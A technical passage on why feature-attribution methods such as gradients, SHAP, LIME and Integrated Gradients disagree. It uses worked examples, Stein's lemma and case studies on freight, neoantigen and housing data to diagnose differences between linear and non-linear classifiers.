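Consider one feature x with mean 0 and variance 1. The normal density q satisfies q′(x) = −x q(x), so integrating by parts gives

∫ f′(x) q(x) dx = −∫ f(x) q′(x) dx = ∫ x f(x) q(x) dx.

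The left side is the average slope of the score. The right side is the covariance of x with the score, which is also the slope of the least-squares line because x has variance 1.

Raanes, Stordal and Lorentzen (2023), in *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation*, state the version for several features, known as Stein's lemma:

mean of ∇f(x) = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f).

The right side contains the weights of the best linear fit to the score, even when the features are correlated. Raanes and colleagues use the lemma in the opposite direction, for problems such as planning oil production. The simulator in these problems provides no gradient, so engineers estimate one by regressing its output on randomly varied inputs. The lemma shows that this regression estimates the average gradient over those inputs, not the gradient at their centre.

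If the features are normally distributed, the mean signed gradient of any smooth classifier equals the weights of a linear model fitted to the classifier's score. Under stronger conditions, its feature ranking also matches that of a logistic regression trained on the labels. *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* (2016) proves that, with normal features and unlimited data, the weights of models such as logistic regression are a constant times the least-squares weights. If the non-linear classifier's probabilities are also correct, they have the same covariance with each feature as the labels do. Its mean probability gradient is then proportional to the logistic regression's weights, so the two rankings agree.

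Real features are rarely normally distributed, and the lemma can fail badly for yes/no features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the score is x₁³ + 2x₂. On these values x₁³ equals x₁, so the linear weights are 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The gradient for x₁ is 3x₁², which is 3 at both values, and the gradient for x₂ is 2, so the ranking is reversed. The gradient describes how the score would change between −1 and 1, but no patient has a value in that range.

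### Interactions and curvature

Stein's lemma concerns signed gradients. Most feature rankings use absolute values, and these can differ from linear weights even with perfectly normal features.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero, and the score is x₁x₂. The covariance of x₁ with the score is the mean of x₁² times the mean of x₂, which is zero. The same holds for x₂, so both weights in the best linear fit are zero. But SHAP splits the product equally, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of multiplied features, so each feature gets x₁x₂/2.

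Now let the score be x₁² + x₂, with independent standard normal features (mean 0, variance 1). The covariance of x₁ with x₁² is zero because positive and negative values of x₁ cancel, so the linear fit gives x₁ a weight of 0 and x₂ a weight of 1. The SHAP values are x₁² − 1 and x₂, and their mean absolute values are 0.97 and 0.80. SHAP therefore ranks x₁ first, although its linear weight is zero.

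The table gives the global importances for both scores when the features are independent and standard normal:

| Score | Feature | Linear weight | Mean signed gradient | Mean absolute gradient | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| x₁x₂ | x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| x₁² + x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| x₁² + x₂ | x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The mean signed gradient equals the linear weight in every row, as Stein's lemma implies. A feature with a large mean absolute gradient and a mean signed gradient near zero has an effect that changes direction, which no linear weight can represent, so both means are worth reporting. Averaging signed values doesn't work for SHAP, because in a linear model xⱼ − μⱼ averages to zero and so does every feature's signed SHAP value.

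Absolute gradients and absolute SHAP values can also rank features differently. If the score is 0.3 sin(10x₁) + x₂, the first term is steep but never changes the score by much. The mean absolute gradients are about 1.91 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, while the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.19 and 0.80. Similarly, in neural networks with noisy gradients, a feature can rank high by gradient and low by SHAP because the score rises and falls rapidly, but only slightly, as that feature changes.

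If a model includes an interaction, a feature's SHAP value, gradient and linear weight can all differ for a single patient. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives an example that amounts to a score with the terms x₁ and 2x₁x₂, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The interventional SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂ − 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7 it is zero, because the feature's own effect of +1 cancels its share of the interaction. The gradient for x₁ at that point is 1 + 2x₂ = −0.4. If the features are normally distributed, the linear weight from these terms is 1, because 2x₂ averages to zero.

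*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* concludes that local explanations need to list interactions separately if the features are correlated. Listing them would distinguish this patient's x₁ from a feature that the model ignores, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features.

*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between explanation methods to how they treat interactions and dependence between features, and it divides the data into regions where these influences are small. The product x₁x₂ shows why this can work. On standard normal data, a single linear fit gives both features a weight of zero. If we split the data by the signs of both features, the best linear fit within each of the four regions gives each feature a weight of 0.80 or −0.80.

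### SHAP values for log-odds and for probabilities

Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds can change a SHAP ranking even for logistic regression. Suppose the log-odds of a disease are

−1.5 + 10 × marker + 3 × rash,

where 10% of patients have the marker, half have the rash, and the two are independent. For log-odds, the mean absolute SHAP values are 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 for the marker and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the rash. For probabilities, they are 0.09 and 0.29. The marker takes a patient's probability almost to 1, and most of its ten units of log-odds are spent where the probability can hardly rise any further. The rash moves most patients between probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82.

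The sign of an attribution can also depend on whether it explains the log-odds or the probability. If a classifier has one feature with three equally common values that give log-odds of 0, 3 and 9, the average is 4, so a patient with log-odds of 3 gets an attribution of −1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.95 and almost 1, with an average of 0.82, so the same patient's attribution for the probability is +0.14.

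*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports both effects, and finds that the disagreement between log-odds and probability attributions disappears when the overall variance is low. This makes sense, because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is nearly straight over a short range. When the variance is high, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and attributions for the probability resemble those for the yes/no decision. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) converts log-odds attributions from Tree SHAP to probabilities and also finds that the order of important features changes.

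### Conditions for agreement

| Score and features | Ranking | What it agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | Gradient | The raw weights |
| Linear score | One patient's Integrated Gradients or interventional SHAP | The weight times the distance from the reference or the mean |
| Linear score | Mean absolute SHAP | The weight times the mean absolute deviation, which gives the order of the standardised weights if all features have the same shape of distribution |
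| Linear score | Root mean square SHAP | The standardised weights |
| Increasing function of a linear score | Gradient, for one patient or averaged | The order of the raw weights |
| Any smooth score, normal features | Mean signed gradient | The weights of the best linear fit to the score |
| Interactions, or curvature with effects that cancel | Mean absolute gradient or SHAP | Not necessarily any linear weights, which may all be zero |

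### Linear approximations over different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight of these methods fit a linear model to the classifier around an input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs where the linear model should approximate the classifier, and in whether the linear model has to match the classifier's slopes or its scores.

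| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small normal noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normal noise of a chosen size | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | The same as SmoothGrad | Scores |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
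| LIME | Random features set to zero, with inputs close to the original counting most | Scores |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, with the Shapley weights | Scores |
| Occlusion | Single features switched | Scores |

SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows. Both average over normal noise around the input, so by Stein's lemma the mean slope from SmoothGrad equals the slope of the line C-LIME fits.

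The earlier non-linear infection classifier shows why the neighbourhood matters. For the patient at 39 °C, the gradient for temperature was 5 per degree, while the average slope that Integrated Gradients used was 2.5. If the temperature falls by 0.1 °C, the log-odds fall by 0.49. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.5, and the average slope predicts 0.25. For a full return to the healthy reference, the average slopes predict the fall exactly, while the gradient predicts twice as much.

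Han and colleagues generalise this into what they call a no free lunch theorem. If an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear model can achieve over all inputs. If the classifier is itself linear, this bound is zero and the theorem implies no conflict.

The pattern also held for a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. A method was judged better at identifying unimportant features if altering the ones it ranked lowest changed the prediction less. Gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the alteration was random noise. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion did best when the features were replaced with zero.

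Neighbourhoods don't explain every disagreement, because the methods also return different quantities. On a linear model, gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return wⱼ, the effect per unit of a feature. If the reference is zero, the other five methods return wⱼxⱼ, the feature's contribution to this particular score. Both describe the linear model exactly, so the choice depends on which one the reader needs. Han and colleagues say the five methods fail to recover the model, and for continuous data they recommend the methods that return wⱼ, which is the right advice for a reader who wants an effect per unit.

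### How much methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement on two tabular datasets, one text dataset and one image dataset. The best-known is COMPAS, which describes 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features and labels each as having a high or low predicted risk of reoffending. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on logistic regression and a neural network, but only LIME and Kernel SHAP on two tree ensembles.

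On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each method in the second. This held on every measure, for both logistic regression and the neural network. The same split between wⱼ and wⱼxⱼ appears on any linear model. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP cannot be the cause of these negative correlations, because the researchers evaluated all 128 coalitions.

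The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset that describes loan applicants with 20 features, and even more on news articles, where each word is a feature. For a neural network that classified the articles by topic, the share of top-11 words that two methods ranked the same was mostly below 0.1. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4.

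For images, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked regions or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which ranked regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Sarpong and Commey say the study by Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the study's text contains no such figure, and a single number would not show this variation.

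Disagreement on the neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so methods are more likely to be wrong in different ways. This may be part of the reason, but it can't explain the disagreement on logistic regression, where the gradient and Integrated Gradients each compute a different quantity exactly.

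They also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, they chose the defendant for whom the two rankings were most similar, but participants still said in 68% of answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When forced to choose, participants picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the comparisons that included it and gradient times input in 7%. Common reasons were the method's theory or publication date and whether the explanation matched their intuition.

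The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary way of resolving disagreements at work or no way at all. That figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules of thumb, and five didn't know what to do.

### References as a cause of disagreement

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and argued that different references cause most of it. For each feature, they correlated the values that two methods gave it across defendants, rather than ranking the features for each defendant. By this measure, all the methods except plain gradients agreed well.

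Integrated Gradients and SHAP values can correlate perfectly across people for each feature, yet rank the features differently for one person. Suppose the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … . Integrated Gradients gives feature j the value fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ), where x′ⱼ is the feature's reference value, and SHAP gives it fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ. For any one feature, these values differ by the same constant for everyone, so they correlate perfectly across people. The constant can differ between features, so the two methods can rank features differently for the same person. For example, if the score is x₁ + x₂ and the means are 0 and 2, a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 gets 1 and 2 from Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero, but 1 and 0 from SHAP.

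Koenen and Wright then trained neural networks on simulated data with known effects, repeating each experiment 200 times. With standardised continuous features, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods correlated strongly with each feature's true contribution. Plain gradients did not, as expected, since the gradient of a linear effect is the same for every observation while the contribution varies. When the features were not centred, methods with a reference of zero became less accurate on non-linear effects, and using the feature means as the reference corrected this.

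The gradient did much better on a different task. The researchers used data with 20 features, only ten of which mattered, and checked for each case whether the ten highest-ranked features were those ten. Plain gradients were almost perfect for linear effects. Integrated Gradients with the feature means as its reference was clearly worse, probably because an important feature gets an attribution near zero whenever its value is close to average. Shapley-based methods did best on non-linear effects once there was plenty of training data.

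These simulations contain no correlated features or interactions, so they show that references alone can produce the disagreement, but they cannot show that interactions matter less. In the x₁x₂ example, both features have zero weight in the linear fit regardless of the reference.

Averaging attributions over cases can remove much of the disagreement between two methods. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, another name for expected gradients, on a neural network that detects arousals in physiological recordings. On single predictions, the rank correlation between the two methods was weak for most recording channels, but their global rankings of the channels were very strongly correlated. Agreement on a global ranking is therefore poor evidence that the methods would agree about a particular patient.

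When two methods disagree, it makes sense to give them the same score, reference and units before asking which is right. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that this question is usually ill-posed until one states the assumptions behind each attribution.

### PatternLocal

Even if those choices matched, all the usual methods would still give suppressor variables non-zero attributions. For linear models, the activation pattern solves this by measuring how each feature varies with the model's score. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear classifiers with a method called PatternLocal.

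PatternLocal starts from a local linear explanation w of one prediction, which can come from LIME, Kernel SHAP or a gradient. It applies these weights to the training data to get a local score w·x for each case, and gives more weight to cases near the one being explained. The attribution to feature j is then

Cov(xⱼ, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ),

where the covariance and variance use those case weights, and λ is a penalty that stabilises the estimate when few cases are nearby. The method uses the local score instead of the true label so that the result still depends on the classifier.

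Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate it with three features built from independent normal variables s₁, s₂ and d:

x₁ = s₁ + d,  x₂ = s₂ − d,  x₃ = d.

The label depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The suppressor x₃ contains no information about the label on its own, but a classifier can use it to remove d from x₁ and x₂, so the best score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The gradient of this score with respect to (x₁, x₂, x₃) is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). When s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor ranks first.

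The covariance of x₃ with the local score is the variance of d times (w₁ − w₂ + w₃). Substituting the gradient into the parentheses gives s₂ − s₁ + s₁ − s₂ = 0, so PatternLocal assigns zero attribution to the suppressor, x₃. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, PatternLocal's average attribution to x₃ was almost zero, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial importance.

However, this proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which is only correct if nearby and distant cases have almost equal weight. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d each have variance 1 and the case weights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the case being explained. The attributions are then proportional to (−1, 1, 1) instead of (−1, 1, 0). As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach the original gradient. A narrow neighbourhood therefore makes the explanation more local but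 gives the suppressor a non-zero attribution.

The main test used a benchmark of 64 × 64 images with small block shapes hidden in noise. In one version the shapes had fixed positions, in another the class depended on the combination of their signs, and in a third they moved and rotated. Smoothing the noise created suppressor pixels in the background. The researchers applied each explanation method to networks with at least 90% accuracy. They scored the method by how far the importance it assigned would have to move to match the true shape, and by the share of importance that fell outside that shape.

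PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on two signs jointly, and when shapes moved in unsmoothed noise. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but matched or did worse than two edge-detection filters. These filters don't use the classifier, so a good score on that task is weak evidence that a method explains the classifier. On brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges, the filters failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's.

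The researchers tuned every method's settings on validation images to match the known shapes. This is fair to the competing methods, but someone with real data would not know the true shapes and would have to choose the neighbourhood size without them. The method also needs training cases close to the one being explained, and features that mean the same thing in every case. Brain scans in a standard position meet the second requirement, but ordinary photographs generally do not.

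## Comparing a linear and a non-linear classifier trained on the same data

People often train a logistic regression and a non-linear classifier, such as a random forest, on the same data and compare their feature rankings. These rankings can differ because the explanation methods differ, and also because the two classifiers learned different things.

### Setting up the comparison

Both classifiers need the same features, coded in the same way, and the same training and test cases. Cases that are near-copies of each other belong on the same side of the split. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (Ombiro and Shibwabo, 2026) compares seven classifiers that detect shaded solar panels from readings taken every few seconds. It keeps each shading episode entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, because otherwise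 a classifier could recognise a test reading from an almost identical training one.

The classifiers should also have similar accuracy on the test cases. If the random forest is clearly more accurate, its ranking may differ because it uses a pattern that the logistic regression didn't capture. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't show that equally accurate models can produce different rankings.

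It is best to explain both classifiers with the same method, the same reference and the same score. If one classifier's weights are compared with the other's SHAP values, a difference could come from the models or from the methods. Using SHAP for both is not enough if the SHAP values are for different scores. In the solar study, the software explained log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost (a widely used program for boosted trees) but probabilities for the other five classifiers, so Ombiro and Shibwabo converted each model's SHAP values to shares of their total.

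Shares make the sizes comparable, but the choice between log-odds and probabilities can also change the order of the features, and shares don't correct for that. Panel-side voltage ranked first for four classifiers, including XGBoost, but only fifth for logistic regression. SHAP explained both XGBoost and logistic regression in log-odds, so the choice of score cannot account for the difference between these two.

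Each classifier should then be retrained several times, with new random seeds and preferably new splits. The agreement between feature rankings from two runs of the same classifier is the baseline for judging the agreement between different classifiers. If two runs of a neural network agree no better with each other than with the logistic regression, the rankings are not evidence that the two types of model differ. Both comparisons should cover all the features, for example with Spearman correlation, and the top few, for example with top-5 Jaccard overlap.

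### Equally accurate models that use different features

In the earlier example, two thermometers always agree, so a classifier that uses only the first makes the same predictions as one that uses only the second. Interventional SHAP nevertheless ranks the first thermometer higher for the first classifier and the second higher for the other. Each ranking correctly describes its own classifier, so more data would not show that one is right and the other wrong.

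With real features the overlap is only partial, but many different models often still fit a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) includes an example in which the importance of a feature about prior offences was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In a set of accurate decision trees, the feature's importance was near 0 or near 1 for most trees. In a set that covered several types of model, many values lay between 0.25 and 0.6.

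Requiring two models to match more closely in accuracy may not make their attributions more similar. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that near-optimal models that differed only in their random starting values often had markedly different attributions. On image datasets, tightening or loosening the accuracy requirement hardly changed how well the attributions agreed.

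However, accurate models sometimes agree on the most important feature. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined 27 accurate models of wine quality from two model families. LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly all of them on every test input. With SHAP, the top feature differed in roughly 10% of comparisons, so some of the agreement may come from LIME's tendency to rank the same dominant feature first in every model.

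*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports the largest comparison of linear and tree-based models. It covered 24 datasets, with four tree ensembles and a logistic regression trained on each. It compared SHAP rankings only for the 68% of test cases where all five models predicted the same class. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. In 88% of the tree–linear comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed.

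On a census dataset, XGBoost relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor who checked whether sex was a top feature would have flagged only the logistic regression. But the relationship feature records whether somebody is a husband or a wife, so XGBoost may have got much of the same information from it.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model, not retraining noise, causes the disagreement. The evidence for ruling out retraining noise is weak. XGBoost models trained with different seeds had identical rankings, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed produces the same model. Neural networks, which do depend on the seed, had a mean correlation of only 0.55 with each other, barely higher than their 0.51 with linear models and with trees.

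Some of the gap between trees and logistic regression may also come from the explanation method, since the study used Tree SHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. When it used LIME for all the models on five of the datasets, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana suggests that LIME's linear approximations make different models look more alike. The study does not separate this effect from the effect of using the same method for every model.

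The paper also includes a theorem that the gap vanishes if the data contain no interactions, but curvature can also cause a gap. The earlier score x₁² + x₂ has no interaction, yet a tree ensemble can learn the effect of x₁ while a linear model gives x₁ a weight of zero.

A more useful contribution is a reliability score for each case, which is the average rank correlation between all pairs of models. When the score for four of the models was above 0.7, the fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as these results, so they may not work on others. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes two other responses to the Rashomon effect. One reports the range of a feature's importance across all accurate models, and the other keeps only the statements that hold in all of them, such as "temperature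 ranks above age".

### The freight study

Balfaqih and Arief followed most of the procedure above in their freight study, the example from the section on measuring agreement. Their data describe 5,964 shipments of medicines, test kits and other health supplies, 76% of which went by air and the rest by truck or ship. Four of the 47 features are numerical: quantity, total value, unit price and weight. The other 43 are yes/no indicators for 38 destination countries and five product groups. The researchers left out freight cost and pack price because they considered both to be close stand-ins for the transport mode.

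When six models were trained on each of 100 random splits, mean test accuracy was 84.3% for logistic regression, 83.3% to 85.0% for three neural networks, 86.7% for gradient boosting and 86.8% for the random forest. The forest's lead of 2.5 percentage points over logistic regression is small but very consistent across the splits, so their accuracies are only roughly equal.

For 20 of the splits, the researchers explained 100 test shipments per model with Kernel SHAP. Across all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.92 between runs. The two tree ensembles had correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, because the many features with almost no importance changed places at random. But their top five features were the most stable, with a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest. One of the small neural networks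 had an overlap of only 0.38, so two runs typically shared fewer than three of their top five features.

As reported earlier, rankings from different models correlated at 0.83 to 0.98 over all features, but their top-5 overlap averaged only 0.44. These figures compare importances averaged over the 20 runs, which removes much of the retraining noise, so most of the disagreement probably reflects differences between the types of model.

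Like logistic regression, the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination, especially Nigeria and Zambia, and on the product group. The largest neural network and the tree ensembles relied more on quantity, price, weight and value, so the models did not divide into linear and non-linear. This may be because some numeric features have non-linear effects. If weight matters mainly within a certain range, for example, a linear model cannot represent its effect well, and a network with two or eight hidden units has limited capacity to do so. Balfaqih and Arief did not test this explanation, but a simple test would be to fit a logistic regression with separate indicators for light, medium and heavy shipments.

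Models with different global rankings can still agree about a single case. For one shipment of test kits to Nigeria, all six models gave air a probability of almost 1 and gave the Nigeria indicator the largest positive SHAP value. Balfaqih and Arief advise logistics teams to act on features that rank at the top in every model and to treat a feature that ranks at the top in only one as a hypothesis to check.

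### Deletion tests and what they reward

Balfaqih and Arief also used a deletion test to check whether the models relied on the features that ranked highest. They replaced the top features with their training averages, without retraining, and measured how much the predictions changed. The table shows the results for five features, averaged over the six models:

| Features replaced | Mean change in predicted probability | Predictions that flipped |
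|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

Replacing the top five features in the SHAP ranking changed every model by at least 14.0 points, while replacing random features changed none by more than 7.2. This is good evidence that the rankings put influential features near the top. However, random replacement is a weak baseline, because five random features include an average of only about 0.5 top-five features.

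Balfaqih and Arief conclude from this test that the models disagree because they use different features. That doesn't quite follow, because any ranking with a few influential features near the top would beat a random one. A better test would delete the random forest's top five features from the logistic regression, and the logistic regression's top five from the random forest. If deleting a model's own top five affects it more than deleting the other's, the models rely on different features.

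The replacement values are another weakness, because no real shipment has the average value of a yes/no indicator. The researchers repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data, which kept each indicator at 0 or 1. The changes were similar (19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features), but a shipment could now be bound for two countries at once. *AttributionLab* (2023) studied this problem with neural networks that were designed so that the important pixels were known. Deletion-style tests were much less consistent with the known answers when the replacement values had not appeared in the network's training.

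Deletion can also miss a feature that has a substitute, as in the earlier "x₁ OR x₂" example. Sarpong and Commey describe another test, called sufficiency, which keeps only the top features and measures how much the prediction drops. Either feature alone would pass in that example, so it makes sense to run both tests.

Finally, deletion tests reward attributions that rank suppressor variables highly. Wilming and colleagues derived the effect for their two-feature example, in which x₂ is the suppressor. They deleted a feature by setting its weight to zero and measured the increase in mean squared error:

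x₁: 2w₁ − w₁² + w₁²s₁²(2c² − 1)

x₂: w₁²c²s₁²,

where w₁ is the weight on x₁, s₁ the standard deviation of its noise and c the correlation between the two noise terms. With the numbers used earlier, the increases are 1.02 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that an attribution that gives high importance to a suppressor appears faithful. It is faithful in the sense that the classifier needs the suppressor, x₂. But a good deletion score is not evidence that the top features are related to the label.

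### The neoantigen study

In the freight study, a high SHAP rank usually meant that the model needed the feature. González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, found a case where a high rank did not mean this. The task was to predict which mutated protein fragments (peptides) from tumours provoke an immune response, so that a cancer vaccine can include them. The dataset has 199 peptides, 129 of which provoked a response. Its seven features include the gene that the peptide comes from and the HLA type, which is the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide to immune cells.

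González trained twelve families of classifier. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, ranged from 0.63 for nearest neighbours to 0.76 for linear discriminant analysis. SHAP gave two opposite accounts of which feature mattered most:

| Classifiers | Gene's share of total SHAP | HLA type's share |
|---|---|---|
| Three linear models, a linear support vector machine and a neural network | 69–82% | 8–14% |
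| Six tree-based models | 0–4% | 37–60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 20% | 23% |

To find out which account to believe, González used ablation, which removes a feature and retrains the model. This shows whether a new model can do as well without the feature, whereas a deletion test measures how much an already trained model depends on it.

| Features used | Mean balanced accuracy over the twelve families |
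|---|---|
| All seven | 0.719 |
| All except gene | 0.714 |
| HLA type only | 0.686 |
| All except gene and HLA type | 0.629 |

Removing the gene made almost no difference to accuracy on average, and six of the twelve families did slightly better without it. Removing the HLA type as well lowered the accuracy of all twelve. Accuracy varied a lot between test folds, so a small benefit from the gene is still possible, but removing a feature with 70% of the true predictive information would have lowered accuracy much more.

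The gene's large share comes from its many categories. All the models received one yes/no column for each category (one-hot encoding), and the dataset has 173 genes for 199 peptides, so most gene columns are 1 for only one peptide. A model that puts a separate weight on each column can use that weight to move the peptide's prediction towards its known label. SHAP was then applied to the same 199 peptides used for training, so these weights appeared very influential. They don't help the model classify a new peptide from a gene outside the dataset.

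González confirmed this with a shuffled-label control, randomly reassigning the values of the gene, HLA and tumour-type columns to peptides, then retraining the model and recomputing the SHAP values. Shuffling keeps the number of categories but removes any connection with the immune response. After five shuffles, the real gene column's share was between 0.98 and 1.04 times the shuffled column's share in four of the five models that had favoured it. The ratio was 1.45 for the support vector machine, but González drew no conclusion from it because the shuffled runs varied implausibly little.

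The large share is therefore an artefact if read as evidence about immunity, but it accurately describes the fitted models, whose predictions for these peptides did depend on the gene columns.

In the tree-based models, the HLA type's SHAP share was 2.3 to 4.3 times its share when shuffled, which agrees with the ablation. In linear discriminant analysis, even the HLA type's share did not exceed its shuffled share, although removing the HLA type after the gene lowered that model's balanced accuracy from 0.71 to 0.65. SHAP shares must add up to 100%, so an inflated share for the gene shrinks the shares of the other features. A ratio near 1 therefore means that the share is no evidence of the feature's value, but the feature may still be useful.

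The tree models in this study differed from the linear models and the neural network in how they used the one-hot columns. The split was not between linear and non-linear models, because the neural network is non-linear and its results agreed with those of the linear models. Trees tend to ignore a column that singles out one peptide, and some had settings that forced them to. For example, every leaf of the single decision tree had to contain at least five peptides, and only one gene occurs that often. The trees' tiny gene shares are therefore not independent evidence that the gene is irrelevant.

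Another way to encode a category is to replace it with the share of its training cases that are positive. The gene then has one column and one weight, so González argues that the artefact cannot occur. But if a gene has only one training peptide, the share equals that peptide's label, so the model can still memorise it. Computing each case's share from the other training cases avoids this.

### Two datasets from the NIMO study

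Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, built a model that contains both linear weights and a neural network. It predicts

b + the sum of wⱼxⱼ(1 + gⱼ) over all features j,

where b is a constant and the network computes gⱼ from all the features except xⱼ. The features are standardised, and gⱼ is zero when the other features are at their averages. The weight wⱼ is therefore the gradient for feature j at the average input, which makes it a natural quantity to compare with the weight from a lasso regression.

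Xu and colleagues ranked features in this way for NIMO, a lasso and three other neural models. One dataset covered diabetes progression in 442 patients, with 10 features, and the other covered house prices in 506 areas of Boston, with 13. Both tasks involve predicting a number instead of a class, so there is no choice to make between log-odds and probability. On the diabetes data, body mass index and a blood measurement ranked highest in all five models, and NIMO's SHAP ranking matched the ranking by its weights exactly. On the housing data the rankings were inconsistent, which the researchers take as a sign that non-linear interactions matter there.

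Their published ranks only partly support this. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of models is 0.66 for diabetes and 0.37 for housing, but one model, LassoNet, causes most of the difference. It ranked an area's share of industrial land second, while the other four models ranked that feature twelfth or thirteenth. Without LassoNet, the average is 0.59 for both datasets.

The diabetes data are nearly linear. The housing data are clearly less so, since NIMO predicted house prices much better than the lasso did and its multipliers (1 + gⱼ) were further from 1. Yet the lasso's weights correlate better with NIMO's SHAP ranking for housing (0.78) than for diabetes (0.42). The low correlation for diabetes comes largely from total cholesterol, which ranks third in the lasso and last in NIMO. Other features in that dataset also measure cholesterol, and Xu and colleagues note that models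 may pick different features from such a correlated group. The correlation between two rankings is therefore, on its own, an unreliable measure of how linear the data are.

### Diagnosing a disagreement

When a linear and a non-linear classifier rank features differently, it makes sense to first rule out causes unrelated to non-linearity.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
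|---|---|---|
| Scale | Explain both classifiers with the same method, score, reference and units | The rankings now agree |
| Encoding | Treat all the columns of a category as one feature, shuffle its values and retrain; also retrain without it | The shuffled feature keeps its share, and removing the real one costs no accuracy |
| Instability | Retrain each classifier with new seeds and splits | Runs of one classifier differ as much as the two classifiers do |
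| Curvature | Add squares or ranges of the numerical features to the linear model | Its accuracy rises and its ranking moves towards the other one |
| Interaction | Compare boosted trees that have one split each with deeper trees | The deeper trees are more accurate and rank the features differently |

A useful first step is to compare how SHAP values and standardised weights rank the features of the linear classifier. If the rankings differ, part of any disagreement between the linear weights and the non-linear classifier's SHAP values comes from the change of measure, not the change of classifier.

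The encoding check involves both shuffling a feature and removing it, because neither test is enough alone. A shuffled feature can keep its share even if the original is useful, as with the HLA type in linear discriminant analysis. Removing a useful feature may not reduce accuracy if another feature can replace it, as with the second thermometer.

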